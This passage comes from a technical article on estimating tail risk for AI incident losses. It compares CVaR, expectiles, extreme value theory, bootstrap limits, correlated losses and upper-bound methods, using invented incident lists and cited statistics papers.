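τ × Σ π(k,i) × E[excess of harm i, when harm k is above x(k)] = (1 − τ) × Σ π(k,i) × E[shortfall of harm i, when harm k is below x(k)].

The sums run over every kind of harm i, and incidents that don't meet an expectation's condition count as zero in it. The user chooses the matrix of weights π(k,i). If one harm is deaths and another is money, each sum adds excess deaths to excess dollars. With all the weights equal to 1, two deaths and $5 million add up to 7 if the unit is millions of dollars, and to 5,000,002 if it is single dollars. Maume-Deschamps and colleagues prove that changing the units requires a matching change in the weights, so the weights act as an exchange rate between harms.

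They also suggest taking the weights from the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how much each loss varies and how much the losses vary together. The choice of units then doesn't matter, but the exchange rate depends on how variable each harm is in the dataset rather than on how bad it is for the people affected. This method also requires finite variances, so it fails for a power law with an α of 2 or less. Multivariate expectiles are better suited to their original uses, such as dividing an insurer's capital between lines of business whose losses are all in money.

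### One scale or several

The best argument for a single scale is that some incidents cause many kinds of harm. Paeth and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Families suffered severe financial hardship, many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. If each kind of harm were ranked separately, the scandal might not be the worst case in any ranking. People who set budgets or safety rules also have to weigh different harms against each other, and the weights they use are harder to see if they don't state them.

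However, a combined figure hides a value judgement that readers may reject, and it mixes more reliable data with less reliable data. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that data on tangible harms such as injuries and financial losses are more consistent and less noisy than data on intangible ones. On a single scale, a few doubtful ratings for harm to democracy could determine the CVaR of a list that also contains well-documented deaths.

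Insurers already have a suitable scale, because they can measure every incident by what they would have to pay. Regulators and researchers don't, so they would do better to publish separate CVaRs for dollars and deaths. They could also combine the two, using several dollar values per death, and report the range of results. For harms that have only ratings, they should report the number of incidents at or above a stated rating instead of a CVaR or an expectile.

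## How many incidents does a tail estimate need?

The 90% CVaR of 65 and the 0.9 expectile of 34.6 describe the twenty invented incidents exactly. An insurer needs the same figures for incidents that haven't happened yet. The simplest way to estimate them is to treat the list as the whole severity distribution, giving each incident a probability of one in twenty. Statisticians call the result a plug-in estimate, and it depends heavily on the largest incident (figures in millions of dollars):

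| | 90% VaR | 90% CVaR | 0.9 expectile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty incidents | 10 | 65 | 34.6 |
| Without the loss of 100 | 10 | 20.5 | 11.5 |
| With a second loss of 100 | 30 | 96.7 | 50.5 |

Deleting one incident cuts the CVaR by 68% and the expectile by 67%, so neither measure is the safer choice here.

### Standard errors

The standard error of an estimate is roughly how far it typically falls from the true value. If incidents are independent draws from one distribution with a finite variance, the standard error of a plug-in CVaR in large samples is approximately the standard deviation of the incidents' excesses over the VaR (zero for most incidents), divided by 1 − p and by the square root of the number of incidents. For the twenty incidents this is 19.9/(0.1 × √20), or about 44. *Statistical inference for expectile-based risk measures* (2016) gives the matching formula for expectiles,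 which yields about 22. The standard errors are 68% of the CVaR and 62% of the expectile.

The usual 95% interval for the CVaR, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from −22 to 152. Harms can't be negative, so the normal approximation behind this interval is poor with so few incidents. Bartl and Eckstein (2026) point out in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of the Expected Shortfall Risk* that the approximation also requires the VaR to change smoothly around the chosen level, but in the invented list the VaR jumps from 10 to 30 at exactly 90%.

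Worse, the standard error comes from the same incidents as the estimate. An analyst who had only the nineteen milder incidents would report a CVaR of 20.5 with a standard error of about 10, and a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 41. That interval excludes 65, and the analyst could not tell from the nineteen losses that it was too narrow.

For a known distribution, the same formula shows how many incidents would bring the standard error down to 10% of the CVaR:

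| Severity distribution | Incidents for a 90% CVaR | Incidents for a 99% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 170 | 630 |
| Pareto, α = 4 | 180 | 1,900 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 430 | 4,400 |
| Pareto, α = 2.5 | 940 | 9,600 |
| Pareto, α = 2 or less | No finite standard error | No finite standard error |

Even a 10% standard error gives a 95% interval of about 20% either side of the estimate. In the MIT tracker, at most 332 incidents have a direct financial rating above the lowest level. Even if all of them had dollar figures and α were 3, they would be too few to estimate the 90% CVaR with a 10% standard error.

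### Slower progress in heavy tails

With a finite variance, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of incidents, so halving it takes four times the data. Heavier tails are worse because the largest loss matters so much. In a power law the largest of n losses grows roughly as n^(1/α), and its effect on an average is that amount divided by n. When α is between 1 and 2 this effect sets the size of the error, which therefore shrinks as

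n^(1/α)/n = n^(−(α − 1)/α).

| α | Error shrinks as | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.2 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times | 1 million times |
| 1.1 | n^(−1/11) | About 2,000 times | 100 billion times |

CVaR and expectiles are both weighted averages of losses, so the table applies to both. *Expectile Asymptotics* (Holzmann and Klar, 2015) proves that a sample expectile approaches the true one as long as the mean is finite. When α is between 1 and 2, though, its error follows a heavy-tailed stable distribution instead of a normal one, so an occasional sample gives a wildly wrong estimate. When α is 1 or less, neither measure is finite, so more data does not help.

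An insurer doesn't know α in advance, and 1,000 incidents might be plenty if α is 4 but nearly useless if it is 1.1.

### The limits of any method

VaR is easier to estimate. Shevchenko describes a confidence interval for it that uses only the ranks of the losses. Each incident has a 90% chance of being no worse than the true 90% VaR, so there is a 12% chance (0.9^20) that all twenty are no worse, which would put the true VaR at or above the largest loss on record. It takes 29 incidents to be 95% confident that the largest loss is above the 90% VaR, and 299 for the 99% VaR. These numbers hold for any continuous severity distribution.

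No such numbers exist for CVaR. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) gives error bounds for VaR without any assumption about the tail, but its bound for CVaR assumes that the tail is not heavy.

Suppose every failure of one AI product costs $1 million, and a second product is the same except that 1% of its failures cost $1 billion. The 90% CVaR is $1 million for the first product and about $101 million for the second. But there is a 37% chance that 100 failures of the second product include no billion-dollar loss, which would make its record identical to the first product's. Any method would then give both products the same estimate, which must be wrong by about $50 million or more for at least one of them.

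Bartl and Eckstein use a similar pair of distributions to prove a limit on every possible estimator. At best, the chance of an error above a given size falls exponentially as the number of incidents, n, grows. The plug-in estimate reaches this rate only when the tail is very thin. In a Pareto distribution with α above 2, its chance of a large error falls no faster than n^(−(α − 1)), so when α is just above 2, doubling the data at best about halves that chance. A single incident can cause a large error. The 90% CVaR of 1,000 incidents is the average of the worst 100, so one loss of $10 billion is enough to push it above $100 million.

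Bartl and Eckstein propose an estimator that comes close to the best possible rate:

1. Calculate the plug-in CVaR from all the data.
2. Split the data into blocks and calculate a plug-in CVaR for each block.
3. Find two values near the middle of the block estimates, such as their 50th and 60th percentiles.
4. If the overall estimate is outside the range between these values, move it to the nearer end.

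One enormous loss affects only one block, so it can't move the median of the block estimates very far. The range extends further up than down because the block estimates are skewed and their median is usually too low.

Bartl and Eckstein tested the method on a million simulated datasets, each with 3,250 losses from a Pareto distribution with an α of 2.2. The true 90% CVaR was about 5.2. The plug-in estimate was off by more than 1 in 13,637 datasets, compared with 1,568 for the new method. The highest plug-in estimate was 99, while the new method's estimates never went above 7.8. The new method mainly protects against rare, very large errors. When the simulated losses had no extreme values, the two estimates were nearly the same.

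The new method is also less sensitive to false entries. In another simulation, altering three of the 3,250 losses badly distorted the plug-in estimates but barely affected the new ones. That would be useful for AI incidents, where the largest figure may be an allegation, but the method discounts the largest loss in the same way when it is real.

The method needs far more data than AI incident records contain. Its guarantee requires a finite variance and, with the constants that Bartl and Eckstein prove, at least 50,400 observations at a 90% level. They expect that better constants are possible. The method also did better than the plug-in estimate in simulations with an α of 1.5, where the guarantee doesn't apply. But the simulated datasets were about twice the size of the MIT tracker, and every loss in them was an exact number. Bartl and Eckstein say that methods like theirs, which assume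 no particular shape for the distribution, "must fail" when only about three observations are in the tail.

Another approach leaves out losses above a cap. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) does this for heavy-tailed distributions and uses an assumption about the tail to bound how much harm is left out. With little data, the estimate depends largely on the cap. For the twenty incidents, any cap between 30 and 100 reduces the estimated CVaR from 65 to 20.

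### Why most small samples understate the tail

The plug-in CVaR is too low on average because it is the lowest value that Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives for the sample over all trial cut-offs. If an analyst could use the correct cut-off for the whole distribution, the formula's result would be right on average. The plug-in estimate can never be higher than that result and is often lower.

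Suppose the twenty invented incidents were the true distribution, and many analysts each drew a new sample of twenty from it. Their estimates of the 90% CVaR would average 56, but the true value would be 65. About 49% of the estimates would be too low and 26% too high.

A heavier tail makes the typical sample more misleading. In a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.5, the worst 1% of incidents account for 46% of the harm from the worst 10%. A list of twenty incidents has an 82% chance of containing none of that worst 1%. The other 18% of lists tend to give estimates that are much too high. If the smallest loss is $1 million, losses in the worst 1% average $65 million. A single loss of that size in a list of twenty would put the estimated 90% CVaR above $32 million, when the true value is about $14 million.

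Pitera and Schmidt (2020), in *Estimating and Backtesting Risk Under Heavy Tails*, measured this problem in simulations where each estimate came from only 50 losses. They used tail indices of about 4.7 and 2.6, with levels of 95% and 92.5%. They calculated the average estimate and also tested how much protection the estimates gave. Suppose an insurer sets aside the estimated CVaR for every loss. The test ranks the cases from worst to best and finds what share of them, starting with the worst, must be added together before the money set aside covers the losses. With the true CVaR, that share should be about 5% at the 95% level and 7.5% at the 92.5% level.

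| Estimate | Average, α ≈ 4.7 | Share of cases (target 5%) | Average, α ≈ 2.6 | Share of cases (target 7.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True CVaR | 6.70 | 5.1% | 7.07 | 7.7% |
| Plain estimate from the sample | 6.14 | 10.0% | 6.80 | 13.6% |
| Estimate from a fitted tail | 6.73 | 7.8% | 7.08 | 12.1% |
| Fitted tail with a correction | 7.66 | 5.7% | 8.03 | 9.2% |

With the lighter tail, the plain estimate was 8% too low on average, and individual estimates had a standard deviation of 1.83. An insurer that relied on this estimate would have believed it had the protection of a 95% CVaR when it had only that of a 90% CVaR.

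The fitted-tail estimates were almost exactly right on average but still gave too little protection. Estimates that are too high don't make up for those that are too low, because the worst shortfalls happen when a large loss follows a low estimate. Pitera and Schmidt's correction simulates the uncertainty in the estimate and raises the estimate to allow for it. The corrected figures averaged about 14% above the true CVaR, but with the heavier tail they still gave slightly too little protection. Anyone setting capital from a short record should therefore hold more than their best estimate of the CVaR.

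### What the bootstrap misses

The bootstrap is a common way to measure the uncertainty in an estimate. A computer draws a new list of twenty from the original twenty incidents, allowing repeats, and recalculates the CVaR. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results estimates the error. According to *Statistical inference for expectile-based risk measures*, the bootstrap should work better for expectiles than estimating the variance directly, because the variance depends on the unknown distribution in a complicated way.

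For the twenty incidents, the results fall into three groups:

| Times the loss of 100 appears in the new list | Share of lists | 90% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 30 or less |
| Once | 38% | Between 50 and 65 |
| Twice or more | 26% | 100 |

A 95% interval from these results runs from 5 to 100. The lower end is a useful caution, but the upper end is just the largest loss on record, which the bootstrap can never exceed. Yet if severities come from one continuous distribution, the next twenty incidents have an even chance of including one worse than any in the first twenty, because the worst of the forty is equally likely to be in either half.

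The ordinary bootstrap can fail no matter how large the sample is. When the variance is infinite, it gives the wrong spread even for a simple mean. *Weak convergence of quantile and expectile processes under general assumptions* (2017) identifies another failure, which occurs when a noticeable share of losses exactly equal the expectile. This could happen if many claims settled for a standard amount.

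### Changing systems

Every calculation so far assumes that incidents are independent draws from a fixed distribution. AI systems change quickly, so older incidents may be of little use in predicting the next one. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, describes the same problem for companies that sell AI subscriptions and need reserves against heavy use. A long window of past data includes periods when models and costs were different, while a short window makes the estimates noisy.

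A short window of data contains few severe incidents. Excluding deepfakes, TechRound's count for 2025 is 167 incidents, so the worst 10% contains about 17 and the worst 1% fewer than two.

Gomes also suggests giving older data less weight instead of dropping it. Suppose a database adds 100 incidents a year and an analyst halves each incident's weight every year. However long the record grows, the weighted average is no more precise than an average of about 300 equally weighted incidents, and the worst 1% of those would be three incidents.

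### Shared causes

Losses can also occur together when products share a foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers adapt for many uses. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, policy types and exclusions, and found no publicly described product that covers this build-up of losses across many customers.

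Leung and colleagues explain that insurers usually handle correlated losses, such as hurricane damage, by watching for an outside trigger and measuring its strength. A faulty model update has no obvious trigger or scale of severity. Records of past failures are also sparse, and customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case.

The effect on an insurer's portfolio follows from a short calculation. Suppose it has n policies, each with a yearly loss of variance σ², and every pair of losses has a correlation of ρ. The variance of the total has n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss per policy:

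σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ².

As n grows, the first part shrinks toward zero and the second approaches ρσ², so adding policies can't reduce the variance below ρσ². The table shows the standard deviation of the average loss as a share of the standard deviation for one policy.

| Number of policies | Independent losses | Correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 10% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 22% |
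| No limit | 0% | 22% |

Gomes also finds that the benefit of a larger portfolio depends on customers' losses being independent, and notes that they are not independent when, for example, a decline in model quality raises every user's costs at once.

An incident record also provides less information when severities are correlated. If all pairs of severities had a correlation of 0.05, the average of 1,498 incidents would be no more precise than the average of about 20 independent ones. Assuming the same correlation for every pair is too simple, since incidents involving different models may have little in common, but the example shows that the number of incidents can overstate how much information they provide. Shevchenko warns that the usual interval for a quantile can greatly understate the error when observations are correlated.

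For failures of a shared model, the number of years on record matters more than the number of incidents. If such a failure has a 5% chance of happening each year, there is a 77% chance that five years of data will contain no such failure, even if the database has thousands of unrelated incidents.

Bartl and Eckstein adapt their method to observations that depend on each other by leaving gaps between the blocks, so it uses only half the data. This works if the dependence fades over time and the distribution doesn't change. It wouldn't solve the problem of a record in which the systems keep changing.

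### Checking a forecast against later incidents

A backtest compares a forecast with what happened afterwards. For VaR, it counts exceedances, which are losses above the forecast. About 1% of incidents should exceed a correct 99% VaR.

With 100 later incidents, a correct forecast has no exceedances 37% of the time. If exceedances are twice as common as the forecast implies, there are none 13% of the time. Observing 100 incidents without an exceedance is therefore only weak evidence that the forecast was right.

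Bank regulators test a bank's 99% VaR model over 250 trading days. Under the "traffic light" rule, which Pitera and Schmidt describe, the model is green with fewer than five exceedances, yellow with five to nine, and red with ten or more. A correct model is rated yellow or red about 11% of the time, and a model with twice the intended rate of exceedances is still rated green about 44% of the time.

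A more reliable test would need about 900 AI incidents. If a regulator rejected any 99% VaR with 15 or more exceedances in 900 incidents, it would wrongly reject a correct forecast about 4% of the time and detect a doubled exceedance rate about 79% of the time. A bank collects 900 daily results in under four years. Comparable AI incidents with known losses are much rarer, and the systems may change before 900 have happened.

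A test of a CVaR forecast must account for the size of the exceedances. Pitera and Schmidt use the same count of worst cases as in their simulations. It starts with the largest loss and counts how many incidents can be included while their total excess over the forecast stays positive. Suppose an analyst had forecast a 90% CVaR of 20.5 from the nineteen milder incidents, and the next twenty incidents matched the full invented list. The losses of 100 and 30 exceed the forecast by a total of 89. Each further loss is below the forecast and reduces this excess, until the eighth incident eliminates it. The count is therefore seven, or 35% of incidents, whereas a correct forecast would give about 10%.

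For an expectile, the test compares total surplus with total shortfall. If the analyst's 0.9 expectile of 11.5 were correct, the surplus would be nine times the shortfall. On the full list, it is only 1.6 times the shortfall.

Both tests would catch these errors, but only because the loss of 100 happened. At higher levels, a CVaR test usually has even less data than a VaR test, because fewer losses exceed the CVaR. With an α of 1.5, there is an 82% chance that none of 100 incidents exceeds a correct 99% CVaR. If losses of every size in the tail are really twice as common as forecast, the CVaR forecast is 37% too low, but there is still a 68% chance that no loss exceeds it.

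Exceedances can also share a cause. A flaw in one widely used model could produce ten in a week, and a regulator who treated them as independent might reject a correct forecast.

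## Can extreme value theory make up for a short record?

A plug-in CVaR cannot exceed the largest loss on record. Extreme value theory removes this limit by assuming a shape for the tail, fitting it to the largest recorded losses and extending it to larger ones.

The assumption has a theorem behind it. Pickands, Balkema and de Haan showed in the 1970s that for a wide class of distributions, the excesses over a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

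P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excesses, and the shape ξ sets how slowly the tail decays. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with tail index α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is negative, losses have a finite maximum. According to *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2016), the class includes all the common continuous distributions in statistics and actuarial science. An analyst can therefore fit the tail without knowing the distribution of the milder incidents.

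### From a threshold to a CVaR

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold u and find the share q of incidents that exceed it.
2. Find the σ and ξ that make the observed excesses most probable (the maximum likelihood estimates).
3. Extend the fitted curve to the level p: VaR = u + (σ/ξ) × [((1 − p)/q)^(−ξ) − 1].
4. Calculate CVaR = (VaR + σ − ξu)/(1 − ξ), which is valid only if ξ is below 1.

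The last formula follows from two properties of the distribution. Its mean is σ/(1 − ξ), and raising the threshold from u to the VaR leaves ξ the same but increases the scale to σ + ξ(VaR − u). The average excess over the VaR is therefore this new scale divided by 1 − ξ, and adding the VaR gives the CVaR.

Suppose a database holds 1,000 AI incidents with exact dollar losses, 50 of them above $10 million. If the fit gives a ξ of 2/3 (an α of 1.5) and a σ of $6.7 million, the 99% VaR is $29 million and the 99% CVaR is $88 million. The 99.9% CVaR is $407 million, although only one incident in the database is likely to exceed the 99.9% VaR.

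Here σ equals ξu, so the tail is a plain Pareto distribution and the CVaR is three times the VaR. If σ were $10 million, the 99% VaR would be $39 million and the CVaR $127 million. Martins-Filho, Yao and Torero (2016), in *Nonparametric estimation of conditional value-at-risk and expected shortfall*, use the simpler formula VaR/(1 − ξ), which would give $117 million. (The "conditional value-at-risk" in their title is a VaR that depends on other variables.) The two formulas agree more closely further into the tail. Their proofs require an α above 4, a condition they admit many financial series don't meet.

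### The Hill estimator

A simpler method estimates only α. If losses follow a power law above some cut-off, the logarithm of (loss ÷ cut-off) has an average of 1/α. The Hill estimator takes the k largest losses, uses the smallest of them as the cut-off, and inverts the average:

α ≈ 1/[average of ln(loss ÷ cut-off) over the k largest losses].

Some versions divide by k − 1 instead of k. Applied to the twenty invented incidents, the version that Chen and Wang give produces these estimates:

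| Losses used (k) | Cut-off ($ million) | Estimated α |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.18 |

Using three losses instead of two changes the CVaR from finite to infinite. Twenty incidents are far too few for this method.

With more data, the logarithms make the estimate less sensitive to a single wrong entry. Suppose the largest loss in the database of 1,000 incidents was $136 million and someone recorded it as $1.36 billion. The plug-in 99% CVaR is the average of the ten largest losses, so it would rise by $122 million. The Hill estimate of α would fall only from 1.5 to 1.4, and the fitted CVaR would rise from $88 million to about $110 million. This is an advantage for AI incident data, but Cirillo and Taleb go too far in saying that such errors change the fitted shape only in the lower decimals.

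### What fifty exceedances can show

The standard error of the Hill estimate is roughly α/√k. With 50 exceedances and an estimate of 1.5, the standard error is 0.21, and the 95% interval for α runs from 1.08 to 1.92. The ratio of CVaR to VaR, α/(α − 1), could then be anywhere from 2.1 to about 13.

| Exceedances | 95% interval for α | CVaR ÷ VaR |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.79 to 2.21 | From infinite down to 1.8 |
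| 50 | 1.08 to 1.92 | From 13 down to 2.1 |
| 200 | 1.29 to 1.71 | From 4.4 down to 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.41 to 1.59 | From 3.5 down to 2.7 |

The first row is close to the best the MIT tracker could support, since 17 is about 5% of the 332 incidents that might have a usable financial loss. If 5% of incidents were again above the threshold, the last row would need 20,000 incidents.

Uncertainty about α also affects the VaR, so the range for CVaR is almost twice as wide as the ratio alone suggests. For the database with 50 losses above $10 million:

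| α | 99% VaR ($ million) | 99% CVaR ($ million) | 99.9% VaR ($ million) | 99.9% CVaR ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92 | 23 | 48 | 77 | 161 |
| 1.5 | 29 | 88 | 136 | 407 |
| 1.08 | 44 | 568 | 369 | 4,750 |

The highest 99% CVaR is about 12 times the lowest, and the highest 99.9% CVaR is about 30 times the lowest.

Even these ranges are too narrow, because they assume that the tail is exactly Pareto above $10 million. The generalised Pareto fit drops that assumption but has to estimate σ as well as ξ. Its standard error for ξ is (1 + ξ)/√k, or 0.24 here, which is 2.5 times the Hill method's. The 95% interval for ξ is 0.20 to 1.13, so the data would be compatible with both a fairly mild tail and an infinite CVaR.

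*Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (Cohen, 2017) considers a cautious analyst who looks at every α above 1, penalises each value according to how badly it fits the data, and takes the highest CVaR after subtracting the penalty. The answer is always infinite, because the CVaR grows without limit as α approaches 1 but the penalty doesn't. For example, with 50 exceedances and an estimated α of 1.5, the observed losses are only about 37 times less probable if α is 1 than if it is 1.5.

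Cohen avoids this by excluding values of α that fit too badly, and then derives a limit on how far into the tail the method works. With N exceedances, an analyst generally cannot claim to estimate a CVaR for less than 1/N of the tail above the threshold, give or take a constant factor. In the example, 1/50 of the worst 5% is the worst 0.1%, so a 99.9% CVaR is about as extreme as the database could support, and the constant might rule out even that.

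### Moving the threshold

Although ξ should in theory stay the same when the threshold is raised, the estimate can change a lot in practice because the theorem doesn't give a minimum threshold.

The theorem covers the lognormal distribution, for example, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a normal curve, but the approximation improves very slowly. If the median loss is $100,000 and the natural logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of 2, the true 99.9% CVaR is $102 million. The table shows what the Hill method would estimate with unlimited data, so none of the error comes from sampling.

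| Losses used | Threshold ($ million) | Estimated α | Estimated 99.9% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 1.3 | 1.06 | $1.9 billion |
| Worst 5% | 2.7 | 1.20 | $430 million |
| Worst 1% | 10.5 | 1.48 | $155 million |

Cirillo and Taleb recommend using the worst 5% as a simple rule that works well for losses, but here it gives more than four times the true CVaR. Using the worst 1% greatly reduces this systematic error, but it leaves only ten losses out of 1,000, so the random error is very large. A generalised Pareto fit usually has less systematic error because it can adjust σ, but it has more random error.

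Analysts normally choose a threshold by looking for where a Hill plot, which shows the estimated α for each k, levels off. Chen and Wang describe a plot for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta that levels off at an α of about 0.85 when it uses roughly the worst 5% of fires, and one for AT&T's share price that never levels off. Another common check is to plot the average excess over each threshold, which should form a straight line if the generalised Pareto distribution fits. Chen and Wang warn that this check fails when the mean is infinite.

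### Extrapolating expectiles

The same approach works for expectiles. Daouia, Girard and Stupfler (2018), in *Estimation of Tail Risk based on Extreme Expectiles*, start from an expectile at a level low enough to leave many losses above it, and extend it using the tail index. Under a power law, the extension from level τ to a higher level τ′ is

expectile at τ′ ≈ expectile at τ × [(1 − τ′)/(1 − τ)]^(−1/α).

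An analyst can get the starting point by minimising the weighted squared distances directly, or by estimating a VaR and multiplying it by (α − 1)^(−1/α), the limiting ratio of expectile to VaR. *Tail risk inference via expectiles in heavy-tailed time series* (2020) extends both methods to losses that depend on earlier losses.

Extrapolation removes any advantage expectiles have in precision. For the 50 exceedances, the second method gives a 99% expectile of about $46 million when α is 1.5. Over the 95% interval for α, it ranges from about $24 million to $430 million, a factor of 18, compared with 12 for the CVaR at the same level. The VaR and the ratio that multiplies it both depend on α, and the expectile is more sensitive because its ratio changes faster than the CVaR's.

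### When the fitted mean is infinite

If the fitted ξ is 1 or more, neither the CVaR nor the expectile is finite, but software may not warn the user. If ξ is 1.2 in the example and σ is again ξu, the CVaR formula still gives a number, −$345 million.

Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, drew attention to how fitting models with an infinite mean affects risk management at banks. Cirillo and Taleb credit them with the phrase "one loss causes ruin", meaning that when the mean is infinite, a single loss can exceed any capital a bank might hold. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024) report that infinite-mean fits are common for catastrophic losses.

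VaR remains finite, but diversification can increase it. Chen and Wang describe a proof that for independent Pareto losses with an α of 1 or less, the VaR of the total is at least the sum of the separate VaRs at every level. With an α of 0.7, the VaR of two such losses pooled together is about 35% more than the sum at high levels. An insurer facing such losses would be better off holding one large policy than two independent ones half the size, whereas pooling normally reduces an insurer's risk.

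Some analysts replace CVaR with the median shortfall, which is the median of the losses beyond the VaR and exists for any ξ. *A multivariate piecing-together approach with an application to operational loss data* (2012) uses it for two sets of bank losses with estimated ξ values of 0.82 and 1.02. CVaR is finite only for the first. But a 99% median shortfall equals the 99.5% VaR, so it doesn't measure how bad the worst half of the tail is and loses the main benefit of CVaR.

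### Putting an upper bound on losses

Cirillo and Taleb argue that the mean only appears to be infinite, and that the true distribution of losses has an upper bound. For example, a loss of $10 billion ruins a bank worth $10 billion, so a loss of $15 billion is no worse for the bank. The bound is so far above the recorded losses that the data look like an unbounded power law.

Their method stretches the losses so that the bound disappears. If Y is a loss, H is the upper bound and L is the lowest loss in the fitted tail, the stretched loss is

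Z = L − H × ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)].

The transformation hardly changes small losses but greatly increases those near the bound. With an H of $100 billion and a small L, a loss of $1 billion becomes $1.005 billion, a loss of $50 billion becomes $69 billion, and a loss of $99 billion becomes $461 billion. The analyst fits a generalised Pareto distribution to Z, reverses the transformation and calculates the average of Y, which must be finite because Y cannot exceed H.

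A cruder alternative is to cut the distribution off at the upper bound H. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, object that this makes risk estimates unstable because it creates a "cliff", with losses possible just below H but not above it.

Cirillo and Taleb applied their method to an earlier analysis of bank losses. For corporate finance, the fitted ξ was above 1. With an upper bound of €100 billion, they found a 99% VaR of €9.7 million and a 99% CVaR of €191 million. Their formula subtracts the same adjustment twice, so the CVaR should be about €200 million.

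They also tested the method on 1,000 simulated losses with a true mean of 5,940. The plain average of the sample was 3,516, while the method gave 5,922. The result is less impressive than it looks because they gave the method the correct upper bound. A Hill plot or a fitted ξ can't supply that bound, since the data look the same whether the bound is ten or a thousand times the largest recorded loss.

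The CVaR now depends on H, which is the obvious objection to this method. Cirillo and Taleb found that halving H to €50 billion lowered the corporate finance CVaR by 13% and left the VaR almost unchanged. They conclude that the results hold as long as H has the right order of magnitude. This is a fair answer for a bank, whose value is public, but reasonable people could choose bounds for AI harms that differ by several orders of magnitude.

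The next table reuses the invented threshold, with 5% of incidents above $10 million, but gives the tail an α of 0.7, at the upper end of the estimates for cyber losses. The 99% VaR is about $100 million under every bound. For simplicity, the calculation counts any loss above the bound as equal to the bound. The smooth method would give about 10% less for the three higher bounds.

| Upper bound | What the bound could represent | 99% CVaR |
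|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | The most an insurer would pay for one event | $430 million |
| $100 billion | The value of an AI developer | $2.4 billion |
| $1 trillion | The value of a very large developer | $5.0 billion |
| $100 trillion | Roughly a year of world output | $21 billion |

The right bound depends on whose losses the CVaR describes. An insurer can work out its bound from its contracts, but must add up the limits of every policy that one event could trigger. Taleb and Cirillo make this point about reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), which can have many capped contracts exposed to the same source of risk. For AI, that source could be a model that many customers use.

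A developer's own losses are limited to roughly the value of the company, but the harm to everyone else can exceed that value. Cirillo and Taleb explicitly leave out losses that spread beyond the bank. A regulator who used the developer's value as H would therefore leave out the damage that a bankrupt developer could not pay for.

For society as a whole, the only firm bounds are extremely high. Taleb and Cirillo use the world's population as the limit for deaths in war. The same limit for AI would be about eight billion deaths, more than 40 million times the toll of the Boeing 737 MAX crash. A CVaR that relied on this bound would mostly reflect an assumption about human extinction and would reflect very little of the recorded incidents.

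The data alone may sometimes indicate an upper bound, through a negative ξ. *Extreme expectile estimation for short-tailed data* (Daouia, Padoan and Stupfler, 2022) develops expectile estimators for that case. Nothing in the AI incident records suggests that their ξ is negative.

### Prior information about α

In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst expresses their initial beliefs about α as a distribution, called the prior, and then updates it with the data. With few AI losses to draw on, the analyst could base the prior on other kinds of loss.

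For a Pareto tail, a suitable prior acts like extra data, so an analyst can give it the weight of a chosen number of imaginary losses. The table combines the 50 exceedances, which alone give an α estimate of 1.5, with priors that carry the weight of 20 losses.

| Prior | Updated α | Chance that α is 1 or less | CVaR ÷ VaR at updated α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | 1.50 | 0.4% | 3.0 |
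| Centred on 0.65, as for cyber losses | 1.09 | 25% | 12 |
| Centred on 2 | 1.62 | 0.01% | 2.6 |

Switching between the second and third priors changes the ratio more than fourfold, even though the real losses outnumber the imaginary ones. Cohen, discussing the variance of a normal distribution, similarly calls using priors to prevent infinite estimates "ad hoc" and worries that the conclusions would depend mainly on the prior.

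Averaging the CVaR over all plausible values of α gives an infinite result in every row, because each row leaves some chance that α is 1 or less. Excluding those values makes the average finite only if the prior also makes values just above 1 very unlikely, since the CVaR grows so fast as α approaches 1. Cirillo and Taleb mention a related result in climate economics, Martin Weitzman's "Dismal Theorem", under which the possibility of extreme losses makes the expected loss useless for ordinary cost–benefit analysis.

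An analyst can still report the median CVaR and a range, as long as they also report the chance that CVaR is infinite. A prior based on cyber losses is a reasonable starting point for AI failures that spread through software, but it is harder to defend for deaths or copyright claims.

### A model of AI losses without data

The closest thing to an AI application is a theoretical paper, *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025). It models an AI system that is stable until a control parameter, such as the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks on the system, crosses a critical value. The system then jumps to a new state and causes a loss that depends on the size of the jump. Perrier concludes that under certain conditions large losses follow a generalised Pareto distribution.

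The model doesn't give an independent reason to expect a heavy tail. In its main example, the jump grows with the square root of the distance past the critical value. Losses are very large only when the parameter is very far past that value, so they follow a power law only if the parameter does. If the probability of large parameter values falls exponentially, the losses have a thinner tail than any power law. Part of the proof assumes that the jump is infinitely large right at the critical value, which contradicts the example.

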